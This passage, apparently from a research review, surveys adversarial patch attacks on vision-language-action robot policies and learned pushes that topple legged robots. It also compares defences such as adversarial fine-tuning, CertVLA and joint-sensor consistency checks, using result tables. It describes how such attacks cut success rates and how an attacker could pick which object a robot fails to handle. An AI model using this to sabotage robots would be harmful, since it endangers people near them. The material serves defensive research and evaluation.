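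The patch starts as random pixels, EDPA makes it steadily more damaging, and the encoder trains on every intermediate version. After 1,000 iterations the patch restarts from new random pixels so that the encoder does not overfit to one pattern.

The table gives OpenVLA's success rates, averaged over the four LIBERO suites. Of the two older attacks, UADA pushes the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones, while UPA targets the arm's direction of movement.

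| Patch in view | Original encoder | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 73% |
| Random | 53% | 73% |
| EDPA | 0% | 34% |
| UPA | 3% | 39% |
| UADA | 3% | 22% |

Fine-tuning removed all the harm from random patches, which are a form of natural variation, but it recovered less than half of the success lost to EDPA. The recovery also differed greatly between suites. Under EDPA, the fine-tuned model succeeded in 61% of trials on Spatial, 26% on Goal and 9% on the multi-step tasks of Long.

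During training, the patch sometimes covers an object that matters to the task. This is a flaw because the loss then trains the encoder to reproduce the features of something it cannot see, which Xu and colleagues warn could make the encoder worse.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, applied the same fine-tuning to OpenVLA-OFT and patched both camera views at once. In the fixed attack, they optimised the patches on the original policy. In the adaptive attack, they optimised new patches on the fine-tuned policy, also for 50,000 steps. Each success rate comes from 500 simulated episodes.

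| Suite | Encoder | No patch | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Original | 97.2% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Goal | Fine-tuned | 96.4% | 96.2% | 85.4% |
| Long | Original | 93.2% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Long | Fine-tuned | 92.6% | 85.2% | 43.8% |

The defence looks almost complete against the fixed attack. The adaptive attack leaves most of the gain intact on Goal, but on Long it removes 41 of the 75 percentage points that fine-tuning added. Much of the apparent protection on Long therefore came from testing with patches made for a different encoder.

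The adaptive figures are upper limits on the policy's worst-case success, because Zhang and colleagues reran EDPA with its usual objective. An attack designed around the weaknesses of the fine-tuned encoder might reduce success further. The figures for the original policy are better established, because Xu and colleagues had measured similar success rates of 19% on Goal and 14% on Long under the same attack.

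The undefended policy would have looked much more robust if only one camera's view had contained a patch. On Long, it succeeded in 68.4% of episodes with a patch in the main camera's view and 48.2% with one in the wrist camera's view, but only 10.0% with patches in both.

### Protection against one attack but not another

Zhang and colleagues also tested the original OpenVLA against a second attack, Attention-Guided Semantic Disruption (AGSD). They compared fine-tuning on EDPA patches with structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), which trains the encoder to correct the attention that an attack has disrupted. All the patches in this comparison were fixed.

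| Suite | Defence | No patch | EDPA | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | 79.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Goal | Fine-tuning on EDPA | 77.2% | 60.4% | 2.8% |
| Goal | SARF | 79.0% | 74.6% | 73.0% |
| Long | None | 53.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Long | Fine-tuning on EDPA | 51.0% | 27.6% | 1.0% |
| Long | SARF | 53.4% | 46.0% | 43.2% |

Fine-tuning on EDPA gave almost no protection against AGSD, even though both attacks use patches on the same cameras. An evaluation with EDPA alone would have missed this. SARF did much better against AGSD, but the same earlier paper introduced both, so SARF's designers knew the attack. SARF's 74.6% against EDPA is better evidence of broader protection. Without a test, it is unclear how much of that protection would survive an adaptive attack on SARF.

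Protection against EDPA also varies between papers. Xu and colleagues reported 26% on Goal after fine-tuning OpenVLA on EDPA patches, compared with 60.4% here, so small differences between defences in separate papers mean little.

### Reusing a defence on other tasks

Fine-tuning on attacked images would be costly if developers had to repeat it for every new task. Zhang and colleagues found a way to reuse it. If fine-tuning changes an encoder's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta^R$, the defence is the difference

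$$\Delta = \theta^R - \theta.$$

They add this update, $\Delta$, to the encoder parameters $\theta_T$ of a policy for other tasks, which gives $\theta_T + \Delta$. The second policy needs no adversarial training. Both encoders must have the same architecture and have started from the same weights, so that each number in $\Delta$ modifies the corresponding parameter.

An update learned on the Spatial suite raised OpenVLA-OFT's success under the fixed attack from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long. Averaging it with an update learned on the Object suite lowered those success rates to 76.6% and 62.0%. The two updates are almost perpendicular (cosine similarity 0.09), so their average is shorter than either, with a length of 7.84 compared with a mean of 10.60 for the two updates.

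Zhang and colleagues restored the averaged update's length by multiplying it by 10.60/7.84, or about 1.35. Success then rose to 95.4% on Goal and 79.4% on Long, close to the results of fine-tuning on those suites directly. Under the adaptive attack, the rescaled update gave 81.2% and 46.6%. Adding the two updates in full, which doubles the average, made the update too large. Success under the fixed attack fell to 74.2% and 54.4%, and clean success also fell.

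This is good evidence that the encoder is at fault. An update learned from images of some tasks protected policies for other tasks, so at least part of the weakness must lie in what the encoders have in common. But all four suites use the same simulated robot, and the transferred updates protected against as narrow a range of attacks as the defences they came from. OpenVLA's success rate on Goal under AGSD was 2.0% with updates trained on EDPA and 71.8% with updates from SARF.

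Zhang and colleagues ran a physical test of $\pi_0$ with printed EDPA patches, using a small tabletop arm and two cameras. For each task, they combined updates learned on two other tasks. They ran 100 trials per task and condition, varying the objects' positions and the camera viewpoints.

| Task | No patch, no defence | Patch, no defence | Patch, transferred defence | Patch, fine-tuning on the task itself |
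|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 82% | 29% | 55% | 59% |
| Open a drawer | 70% | 22% | 47% | 50% |
| Stack a cube | 64% | 18% | 41% | 43% |
| Long task | 56% | 12% | 40% | 42% |
| Average | 68.0% | 20.3% | 45.8% | 48.5% |

The transferred defence recovered about half of the success lost to the patch. The results do not include a printed random patch, so the share of the damage caused by the adversarial pattern is unknown. They also omit the defended policies' success without a patch, which would have shown how much the defence itself reduces success on a physical robot.

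### Three kinds of error

That cost is the subject of an older objection. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, argue that average accuracy conceals how a network's mistakes affect a robot. They distinguish three kinds of error by where the network's loss exceeds a chosen threshold:

- A transient error occurs at a single input, while every other input within a small distance has a low loss. A robot might misread one camera frame and read the next correctly.
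- A systematic error occurs at every input, as when a steering network always points too far left.
- A conditional error occurs in one region of inputs, where the average loss is above the threshold although the average elsewhere is below it.

Lechner and colleagues tested a robot that follows a person at a distance of about a metre. One network recognises gestures in camera images and switches the following on or off. They trained three versions of this network, with image perturbations of up to 0, 1 and 2 brightness levels out of 255. In seven scenarios without an attack, these versions made 2, 2 and 18 mistakes that changed the robot's mode. They interpret the 18 mistakes, which occurred across all seven scenarios, as transient errors.

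A second network turns a laser scan into one of seven movements. Here they generalised adversarial training so that it could enforce a safety rule. Training minimised

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L(y_i, f_\theta(x_i)) \;+\; \lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k \max_{x\in D_i} L(z_i, f_\theta(x)).$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on $n$ demonstrations. Each set $D_i$ contains scans with an obstacle less than 20 centimetres ahead, and $z_i$ stands for any movement that is not forward. The method computes an upper bound on the loss over each set, so it can guarantee that the finished network obeys the rule.

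The ordinary network handled all seven scenarios, although an adversarial scan could make it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres ahead. Networks trained with three increasingly strict versions of the rule handled five, four and none of them. With the two milder versions, the robot failed only while moving forward near the boundary of the forbidden region, so these were conditional errors. The trials produced no separate example of a systematic error, which in the paper's theory is a conditional error whose region covers every input.

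The theory is weaker evidence than the trials. Its main theorem is that, under certain assumptions, the network's expected loss is at least as high outside the sets $D_i$ as inside them. This compares one network's loss in two regions, so it does not prove that adversarial training makes a network worse than ordinary training would.

The gesture result also has a simpler explanation. Lechner and colleagues fine-tuned only the last few layers of that network and left the layers that extract visual features unchanged, so the experiment mostly shows that a few final layers cannot make up for a fragile encoder. With the larger perturbations, the network classified just 32.5% of its attacked training images correctly, about what guessing among three gestures would achieve.

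### Larger networks and smaller losses

A follow-up study, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), trained whole networks and tested 456 models on three tasks, including gesture recognition. The table shows some of the gesture results. The study measured clean accuracy on a new set of images that resembles real use, and accuracy under attack on the validation set, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels. Weight perturbation refines adversarial training by also disturbing the network's parameters.

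| Network | Parameters | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 24 million | None | 93.5% | 2.3% |
| ResNet50 | 24 million | Up to 4 levels | 68.6% | 77.0% |
| ViT-Small | 22 million | None | 94.1% | 0.8% |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | None | 85.9% | 20.8% |
| ViT-Large | 304 million | Up to 8 levels, with weight perturbation | 88.9% | 89.7% |

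The largest vision transformer was about five percentage points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary network but 89 points more accurate under attack. Lechner and colleagues cite a theoretical reason to prefer large networks: smoothly fitting $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each takes at least $nd$ parameters. For the roughly 1,800 training images here, each with 196,608 numbers, that is about 360 million parameters. ViT-Large comes close, while ResNet50 has less than a tenth as many.

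Adversarial training did much worse at driving. The networks had to predict the curvature of the road from a camera image and steer a simulated car. None of the networks trained on large perturbations drove safely, whereas most of the ordinary networks completed all 200 runs in familiar summer and winter conditions without a crash. Adversarial training also led to more crashes in autumn and at night, which the training data did not include.

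Lechner and colleagues conclude that the loss of clean accuracy still outweighs the gains by an order of magnitude. This conclusion fits the driving results better than the best gesture result, whose clean accuracy of 88.9% exceeds the 80% they treat as acceptable on these images.

VLA models in 2026 show much smaller drops in clean success. Fine-tuning on EDPA lowered the clean success of Zhang and colleagues' policies by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points. EDPA's patches cover only about 5% of the image, whereas Lechner and colleagues' attacker could alter every pixel. Half of the fine-tuning objective is also there to preserve the features of clean images, and the encoders are large pretrained transformers, the type of network that performed best in the gesture task.

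The newer results do not fully answer the objection. Zhang and colleagues measured clean success in the standard simulated scenes, but adversarial training harmed the driving networks particularly in unfamiliar conditions. A defended VLA model might have a similar weakness that these tests would not detect.

### Defences that do not train on attacks

Other defences try to stop a patch from influencing the policy's decisions. Wang and colleagues found that simple filters such as blurring offer little protection. *Detect and Suppress* (2026) describes a method that intervenes in the model's internal representations while the robot is working, without altering the image or the weights.

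The three methods below differ in what their developers tested as well as in how they work. Only two faced adversarial inputs.

| Method | Adversarial inputs | Attack adapted to the defence | Natural variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertVLA | Patches and object textures | Covered by a proof if every check passes | Random masking of the image |
| Check against joint readings | Patches and a picture of a second arm | Two versions tested | Lighting and backgrounds, for detection only |
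| StableVLA | None | None | Noise, blur, weather and obstructed lenses |

### What CertVLA certifies

*CertVLA* (Lu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from image classification that covers parts of the image in turn. The defender chooses square masks so that wherever a patch up to a certain width appears, at least one mask hides it completely. Masks $M$ pixels wide and placed $s$ pixels apart can hide any patch up to $M - s + 1$ pixels wide, so 75-pixel masks placed 38 pixels apart work for patches up to 38 pixels wide.

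The policy first computes an action $A_i$ from the image with mask $i$ in place. It then adds each possible second mask $j$ and computes another action, $A_{i,j}$. The robot may use $A_i$ with a certificate only if

$$d(A_{i,j}, A_i) \le \tau\,(Q_{i,j} + \epsilon) \quad \text{for every } j.$$

Here $d$ measures the difference between two actions, $Q_{i,j}$ is how much that pair of masks normally changes the action on clean images, $\tau$ is a shared tolerance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. One of the second masks must hide the whole patch, though the defender does not know which. With that mask in place, the policy computes the same action as it would without the patch. So if $A_i$ passes every check, it is close to an action the attacker could not influence. This holds for any patch pattern, even if the attacker knows the defence.

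The guarantee assumes that the altered pixels fit inside a square of the stated size in each camera view. If no mask passes all its checks, the robot acts on the most consistent candidate without a certificate. An episode counts as certified only if every decision in it passes.

The certificate guarantees that the actions are consistent, but not that the task succeeds. To guarantee success, Lu and colleagues add the condition that the robot completes the task whenever all its actions stay within tolerance of the patch-free ones. They set the tolerance from clean episodes so that a new clean episode of the same kind fails the checks with probability at most $\alpha$, and their main results use $\alpha = 0.5$. A lower $\alpha$ would certify more episodes but let the certified actions stray further.

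The table gives averages over the four LIBERO suites. "Certified" is the share of episodes that succeeded and also passed every check.

| Model | Patches, success | Patches, certified | Textures, success | Textures, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, also fine-tuned on masked images | 94.0% | 82.5% | 70.3% | 56.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0% | 94.0% | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| $\pi_0$ | 83.5% | 61.8% | 84.0% | 62.5% |
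| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 90.8% | 76.5% | 94.5% | 88.5% |

These success rates under attack are high, but OpenVLA's 94% is also higher than the 75% that Xu and colleagues measured for the standard model without a patch. The extra fine-tuning must have improved the policy in other ways, so the defence does not account for the whole result. Against textures on the Long suite, the two OpenVLA models succeeded in only 37% and 40% of episodes. The certified rates were measured under the attacks that Lu and colleagues used, and a different patch could cause more checks to fail.

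On a physical arm with $\pi_{0.5}$, a patch reduced success from 9 of 10 trials to 4, and CertVLA raised it to 6, of which 3 had a certificate. A difference of two trials could easily be chance. The method also needs a lot of computation. With 64 masks, each certified decision takes at least 65 runs of the policy, and checking every pair of masks takes more than 4,000.

### Comparing the image with the robot's joints

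A patch can change the camera image but not the readings from the robot's joint sensors. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Li and Xu, 2026) uses this difference to detect attacks. The method suits patches like those of VLA-Hijack, which suppress the features of the real arm and imitate an arm somewhere else.

The method first uses the joint angles, the manufacturer's model of the robot and the calibrated camera position to calculate which tiles of the image should contain the robot. It then examines the features that the policy's own encoder computes for each tile. From clean images, Wang, Li and Xu fit one Gaussian distribution to the features of robot tiles and another to those of background tiles. A tile whose features fit the robot distribution better receives a larger weight $r_k$, and the weights add up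 to 1. The mismatch is

$$D = \sqrt{\sum_k r_k\, d_k^2},$$

where $d_k$ is the distance from tile $k$ to the nearest tile that should contain the robot. If the encoder locates the arm correctly, the weight falls on tiles with $d_k = 0$ and the mismatch is close to zero. A patch that looks like an arm moves weight to a distant tile and raises it.

When the mismatch $D$ exceeds a threshold, the method uses gradients to find the tiles outside the robot's expected area that contribute most to it. It then masks those tiles in the encoder's attention, adding more tiles until $D$ falls below the threshold or the method reaches a fixed limit. This requires no adversarial examples or retraining, but the joint readings and camera calibration must be trustworthy.

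For every attack on OpenVLA, a randomly chosen attacked image had a larger mismatch than a randomly chosen clean one at least 97% of the time, on average over the four suites. The joint-based check had its clearest advantage over five image-only methods when the attack was an ordinary picture of a second robot arm. It separated those images from clean ones 97% of the time, compared with 50% to 78% for the other methods. Against optimised patches on $\pi_0$, one of the five did slightly better than the joint-based check.

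Success rates under attack also recovered with the defence. With 100 episodes per suite, OpenVLA's average success under EDPA rose from under 1% to 62%, compared with 68% without a patch or defence. Under VLA-Hijack, $\pi_0$ rose from 21% to 89%, compared with 92%. The defence barely changed success rates when there was no patch. On a physical arm, OpenVLA put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without a patch, 5 with a patch, and 16 with both the patch and the defence.

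Wang, Li and Xu also designed two adaptive attacks based on UADA. One preserved the features of the real arm, and the other directly minimised $D$. When the constraint was strong enough to stop the first from disturbing the arm's features, or the second from raising the mismatch, the attack was about as harmful as a random patch. These tests are useful but cover only OpenVLA on the Spatial suite.

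In a separate test with changed lighting and backgrounds, the mismatch still distinguished attacked images from clean ones at least 90% of the time in every suite. This test measured how well the detector tolerates natural variation, not whether the policy still completes its task in those conditions.

The main limitation is that an attack could change how an object appears without changing how the robot appears. For example, a patch that makes a bowl seem to be somewhere else might not produce any mismatch. Wang, Li and Xu acknowledge this, but expect such attacks to require more knowledge of the task and to transfer less well.

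### StableVLA and ordinary image corruption

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that more data is not the natural remedy, because no dataset can include every disturbance and training on artificially corrupted images can lead a model to memorise particular kinds of noise. They attribute much of the weakness to the projector, a small network that passes features from the visual encoder to the language model.

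Their replacement for the projector compares feature channels across the whole image. If $X$ is a table with one row per image tile and one column per channel, the new module computes

$$G = (XW)^{\top}X, \qquad A = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\tau G), \qquad Z = VA.$$

The matrix $W$ is learned, $G$ measures how strongly the channels vary together, and $\tau$ is a learned scale. The sigmoid turns each entry of $G$ into a gate between 0 and 1, and $V$ is a transformed version of the features. The gates are meant to suppress random noise, on the assumption that it varies independently of the objects in the scene. An ordinary projector runs in parallel to preserve the fine detail that precise movements need. The module adds fewer than ten million parameters.

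Fu and colleagues trained StableVLA on ordinary demonstrations, with mild cropping and colour changes, and tested it on 18 or 19 kinds of image corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. The fairest comparison is with VLA-Adapter, which has the same backbone and training data but a standard projector. Both models had a success rate of about 96% on LIBERO without corruption. Under the most severe corruption, StableVLA averaged 67% and VLA-Adapter averaged 40%. The much larger $\pi_{0.5}$, which had learned from far more robot data, averaged 63%.

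Fu and colleagues tested policies on a physical two-armed robot, adding digital noise and blur to the camera images and obstructing the lens with oil or a plastic cover. StableVLA's average success rate over four tasks fell from 60% to 44%, while VLA-Adapter's fell from 58% to 21%. The success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 83% to 48%, more than twice StableVLA's drop in percentage points, but $\pi_{0.5}$ still completed slightly more trials than StableVLA under corruption.

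These results show that a change of architecture can improve robustness to natural variation without extra data, but Fu and colleagues did not optimise any perturbation to make the policy fail. The gates suppress noise unrelated to the scene, but an attacker can choose a pattern that produces strongly correlated features and might pass through the gates.

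## Whether policies trained on plentiful data resist attack

If policies are fragile mainly because data is scarce, policies trained on plenty of data should be hard to attack. Walking robots are a good first test because their controllers learn by reinforcement learning in simulation, where extra experience takes only processor time. That experience includes the stumbles and recoveries that demonstrations usually lack. The controllers' inputs are also small. One controller discussed below takes 48 numbers per step, compared with more than 21,000 for a small colour image, so by the theorem on data needs it should require relatively little data.

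### Pushes that random tests did not find

In 2024, Shi and colleagues began with that 48-number controller, which senses the robot's own body but not the terrain. They compared their learned adversary with four standard tests on a simulated four-legged robot walking forward on flat ground, with forces of up to 100 newtons on each axis. The tests were a constant random push, random pushes that changed every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions, and a shove lasting a fifth of a second. None of these tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials, while the learned adversary made it fall every time.

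A thousand trials without a fall suggest that random pushes topple this robot less than about 0.3% of the time, but pushes chosen by an adversary could topple it more often.

Besides optimisation, the adversary had the advantage of being able to change its push at every control step, but speed alone does not explain the result. An adversary limited to five changes a second still knocked the robot over in 1.4 seconds. Shi and colleagues also gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to knock it over with joysticks, which controlled the pushes and could override the robot's sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, taking 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average.

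This controller had plenty of training experience, but little of it was relevant because it included no random pushes. The controller from the DARPA underground contest was harder to attack, since its developers had trained it for caves and snowy mountains and it rarely failed in the field. The adversary could change the velocity commands by up to 0.5 metres per second, distort the robot's estimate of its orientation by up to 3 degrees, and apply up to 15 newtons to the feet. Attacks that used only one of these methods failed, but every combination of two or three made the robot fall.

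An attack using commands and orientation errors also worked on the physical robot. It failed both on the robot and in simulation when the orientation error was at most 2 degrees. The robot's own estimator was sometimes wrong by almost 3 degrees while it walked indoors on flat ground, so the errors were realistic in size, although they would rarely occur in such a damaging order by chance.

### What retraining repaired

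Retraining the simple controller on one-sided pushes had left it vulnerable to pushes from the other side. Retraining worked better for the contest controller. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned it in simulation, replacing the usual random disturbances with the learned adversary 5% of the time, and then trained a new adversary against it. The new adversary could not make the robot fall in simulation or on hardware, even with orientation errors of up to 5 degrees. The robot also followed its commands about as accurately as before.

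This is fairly strong evidence because the second attack was adaptive. A successful attack could still exist, since each run of the method tends to settle on a single strategy, and the strategy also depends on the adversary's reward. In a separate test, an adversary whose reward was the negative of the robot's walking reward learned to make the robot walk badly but not to topple it.

Shi and colleagues tested more directly whether broader experience helps. They trained one controller with random pushes of up to 100 newtons and another without them, then trained an adversary against each. They lowered the adversary's force limit until the robot stayed upright to find the smallest force range that could still topple it. Random pushes in training raised this threshold, so broader experience helped. However, an adversary limited to the same 100 newtons could still topple the robot, and fine-tuning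 on adversarial pushes raised the threshold further.

### Selective attacks on a humanoid

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, made a similar comparison on the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 degrees of freedom. Their adversary can distort the sensor readings, the map of the terrain, the controller's actions and the strength of the motors. At each step $t$ it also decides whether to attack at all ($b_t = 1$) or to wait ($b_t = 0$), and it maximises

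$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \hat R_t\Big] - \lambda \sum_t b_t .$$

The reward $\hat R_t$ is high when the robot tilts, shakes or falls, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each attack. The adversary learned to attack as the robot stepped onto a staircase rather than on flat ground.

Training alternated between the adversary and the controller. For comparison, some controllers trained with random disturbances of the same kinds and within the same limits (domain randomisation), and others trained with no disturbances.

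| Training | Success under random disturbances | Success under learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| No disturbances | 77.3% | 0.0% |
| Domain randomisation | 94.4% | 0.0% |
| Selective adversarial training | 97.4% | 95.7% |

Domain randomisation raised robustness to ordinary disturbances by 17 percentage points but left the robot unable to withstand the adversary. The last two controllers would have scored almost equally in a test with random disturbances alone. Because success cannot fall below zero, the table cannot show whether domain randomisation made attacks on this robot any harder, as it did for the four-legged robot. The 95.7% is less well supported than Shi and colleagues' result because Zhang, Cao and colleagues do not report training a new adversary against the finished controller.

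When the adversary attacked at every step, the controller became overcautious, and at high attack strengths it walked worse in undisturbed conditions than a controller trained with domain randomisation. Attacking only at selected steps caused less of this harm.

Selective adversarial training also made the physical robot more robust to natural variation. With 20 trials per terrain, its success rate rose from 45% to 85% on stairs, from 55% to 90% on slopes, and from between 70% and 80% to at least 90% on gravel, sand and grass. Lechner and colleagues' driving networks performed worse in unfamiliar conditions after adversarial training, but these results show that this does not always happen.

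### Vision-language-action models with large training sets

VLA models draw on plentiful data for both control and vision. OpenVLA learned from 970,000 robot episodes, and its visual encoder combines DINOv2 and SigLIP, two networks already trained on very large image collections. The largest versions of both were among the most robust models in Zimmerli and colleagues' comparison, which used no gradient-based attacks. But the EDPA patch, which attacks only the encoder, made OpenVLA fail every trial. Starting from well-trained networks evidently did not protect the encoder, though training on robot data may have altered it.

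Newer policies have the same weakness. Liu and colleagues optimised a single patch against the policy FastWAM, then tested it unchanged on four other policies in simulation. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, which use predictions of how the scene will change. Each success rate in the table comes from 400 trials.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
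| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% |
| $\pi_0$ | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% |

The random patch lowered $\pi_0$'s success rate by about 17 percentage points, and the optimised pattern lowered it by another 52. The patch lay beneath an object the robot had to handle, and its effect depended heavily on its position. With the same patch at three other places on the table, $\pi_0$ had success rates of 50% to 77%.

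In tasks with two objects to move, Liu and colleagues put the patch beneath the second. Only 10 of 300 trials succeeded, but in 87% of the failures the robot had handled the first object correctly, so the attack did not simply disorient it. An attacker could therefore choose which object the robot fails to handle by where they place the patch, without computing a new pattern. Printed patches also greatly reduced the success of $\pi_0$ in physical trials by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, so the weakness is not limited to simulation.

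### Why surviving random noise is a weaker result

Large-scale pretraining can make a policy much more robust to ordinary disturbances. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) added changes in camera position, lighting, sensor noise and other conditions to the LIBERO benchmark, and found that policies trained on diverse data tended to withstand them better. In *TBD-VLA* (2026), pretraining raised one model's success rate by 58 percentage points under changed camera positions and by 28 points under sensor noise. But *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) notes that unfamiliar viewpoints and lighting still sharply degrade the performance of models trained on millions of demonstrations.

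Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, tested how pretraining affects a physical arm's performance under image noise. They divided 9,560 demonstrations from the DROID dataset into 33,116 short movements, each with its own instruction. They pretrained one copy of their model on these movements with the camera images and another without them, so the second had to predict actions from the instruction and the robot's state alone. They pretrained a third copy on a mixture of the two formats and gave a fourth no pretraining on robot data.

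All four copies then learned from the same 300 demonstrations of three tasks. Lin and colleagues repeated the test on two of the tasks, pressing a specified button and placing a drink in a specified square, with Gaussian noise added to the images. Each number in the table averages these two tasks over 40 trials.

| Pretraining | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 27.5% |
| With images | 52.5% | 42.5% |
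| Without images | 90.0% | 67.5% |
| Mixed | 82.5% | 70.0% |

Pretraining raised success under noise from 27.5% to between 42.5% and 70.0%, but much of this gain reflects higher success without noise. The model pretrained without images had a success rate 40 percentage points higher than the model without pretraining, both with and without noise, and noise lowered both models' rates by 22.5 points. The two models pretrained with images lost less, 10 and 12.5 points.

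The effect also varied by task. Pretraining with images raised success on the noisy drink task from 15% to 65% but lowered it on the noisy button task from 40% to 20%, though that drop is four trials out of 20 and could be chance. All three pretrained models learned from the same demonstrations, so the differences between them come from how training used the data rather than from its amount.

Lin and colleagues did not test an optimised attack, and tolerance of Gaussian noise is weak evidence that a policy would resist one. In the linear policy described at the start, the worst pattern's effect is about 145 standard deviations from the average effect of random noise, so a tester would never find that pattern by drawing more noise.

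Wu and colleagues found the same gap in simulations on LIBERO-Goal, where a random patch did not harm OpenVLA-OFT's performance but an optimised patch made it fail most trials.

### Does the amount of data matter?

Many policies trained on plentiful data have failed under attack, so plentiful data is not sufficient for adversarial robustness. To find out whether more data helps, researchers would have to train the same architecture on different amounts of data and optimise the same kind of attack against each version.

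No published study appears to have deliberately varied the number or diversity of a robot policy's demonstrations to test how this affects its resistance to attack. Chen and colleagues came closest, but their datasets, from proficient and mixed operators, differed in the operators' skill, and neither dataset consistently produced more robust policies.

Studies that vary the number of demonstrations have not included an attack. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) found that more demonstrations modestly improved the performance of two VLA models when the objects' positions varied. In *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success often did not rise steadily with the number of training episodes and sometimes fell.

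Publishing a large dataset might help attackers as well as developers. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) shows that an attacker can train a substitute policy on recorded behaviour, even from a different controller, and use it to optimise perturbations. The paper leaves to future work how the number and diversity of demonstrations affect such attacks.

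Without a controlled study, comparing existing models trained on different amounts of data is an unreliable way to tell whether more data helps a policy resist attack. Kalra and colleagues' Diffusion Policy, trained only on demonstrations of the Square task, lost nearly all its success on that task under attack, and OpenVLA also lost nearly all its success despite its far larger training set. But the first attack slightly changed every pixel, while the second replaced about 5% of the image, and both success rates were so close to zero that any difference in robustness would not show.

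Robustness can vary greatly with the task or the architecture, even when the amount of data stays the same. Diffusion Policy did far better on Lift than on Square under the same attack, and Chen and colleagues' transformer and convolutional policies performed very differently despite being trained on identical demonstrations.

The ranking of two models can depend on the attack. $\pi_0$ succeeded more often than OpenVLA-OFT in Xu and colleagues' tests with EDPA, but less often with Liu and colleagues' patch. This may be because Xu and colleagues optimised their patches on each target, while Liu and colleagues optimised theirs on FastWAM, which may resemble $\pi_0$ more closely than it does OpenVLA-OFT. Neither ranking shows which model's training data made it more robust.

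A policy's resistance to attack may also depend on its visual encoder. Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, optimised patches on the public vision-language models from which developers had built robot policies, without access to the policies themselves. A patch optimised on OpenVLA's ancestor cut OpenVLA's success rate from 69% to 33%, while a random patch cut it to 49%. The same method barely affected $\pi_{0.5}$, which succeeded in 94% of trials with the optimised patch and 95% with a random one.

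Pang and colleagues give two reasons for $\pi_{0.5}$'s resistance to attack. Its training changed much of the original model, so a patch made on the original works poorly against it. It also produces actions through many denoising steps, which may smooth out the disturbance. They did not test the two explanations separately, and the second is doubtful because denoising did not protect Diffusion Policy. The model's broader robot data could also have contributed.

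A policy that resists transferred patches may still be vulnerable to patches made for it. OpenVLA is among the easiest policies to break with a patch made for it, yet a patch made on an unrelated vision-language model left it at 49%, no worse than a random patch. The physical test of CertVLA showed that patches can also work against $\pi_{0.5}$.

The closest experiment that holds the model fixed comes from traffic prediction rather than robot control. In *STEP*, Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict where vehicles will go. They trained some only on rounD, a small set of recordings from German roundabouts, and others on Argoverse2, a larger and more varied set recorded mostly in the United States. They trained a third group on Argoverse2 and then briefly fine-tuned it on rounD.

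The researchers then altered the vehicles' recorded movements by up to a metre to worsen the predictions at roundabouts. The table gives the average error, in metres, of the best of six predictions. Each row uses an attack optimised on the same type of model trained only on rounD.

| Model | rounD only, no attack | rounD only, attacked | Both sets, no attack | Both sets, attacked | Argoverse2 only, no attack | Argoverse2 only, attacked |
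|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| AutoBot | 1.6 | 14.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 | 5.0 | 9.3 |
| Wayformer | 1.4 | 10.2 | 1.3 | 9.6 | 3.2 | 8.3 |

Schumann and colleagues suggest that the larger, more diverse training set reduced the damage, and the results for AutoBot and Wayformer are consistent with this. However, the attack on the models trained on Argoverse2 was optimised on a different version of each model, which would make them appear more robust even if their training data had no effect. The models trained on Argoverse2 alone were also much less accurate before the attack.

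Under attack, AutoBot trained on rounD had an error between 14.47 and 14.49 metres, whichever of three models the attack targeted and whether it allowed changes of 0.25 metres or 1 metre. Because the error hardly varied with the attack's target or size, it may come largely from some other side effect of altering the recordings. The experiment did not test random alterations, which would have revealed this.

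The models trained on both sets are the closest parallel to a VLA model pretrained broadly and then fine-tuned. Compared with training on rounD alone, training on both sets lowered error under attack by 15% for AutoBot and 6% for Wayformer, but raised it by 2% for ADAPT. The type of model mattered much more. Among the models trained on rounD alone, the attack raised ADAPT's error by about a third, but multiplied Wayformer's by more than seven and AutoBot's by almost nine.

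## Whether planner-generated data improves adversarial robustness

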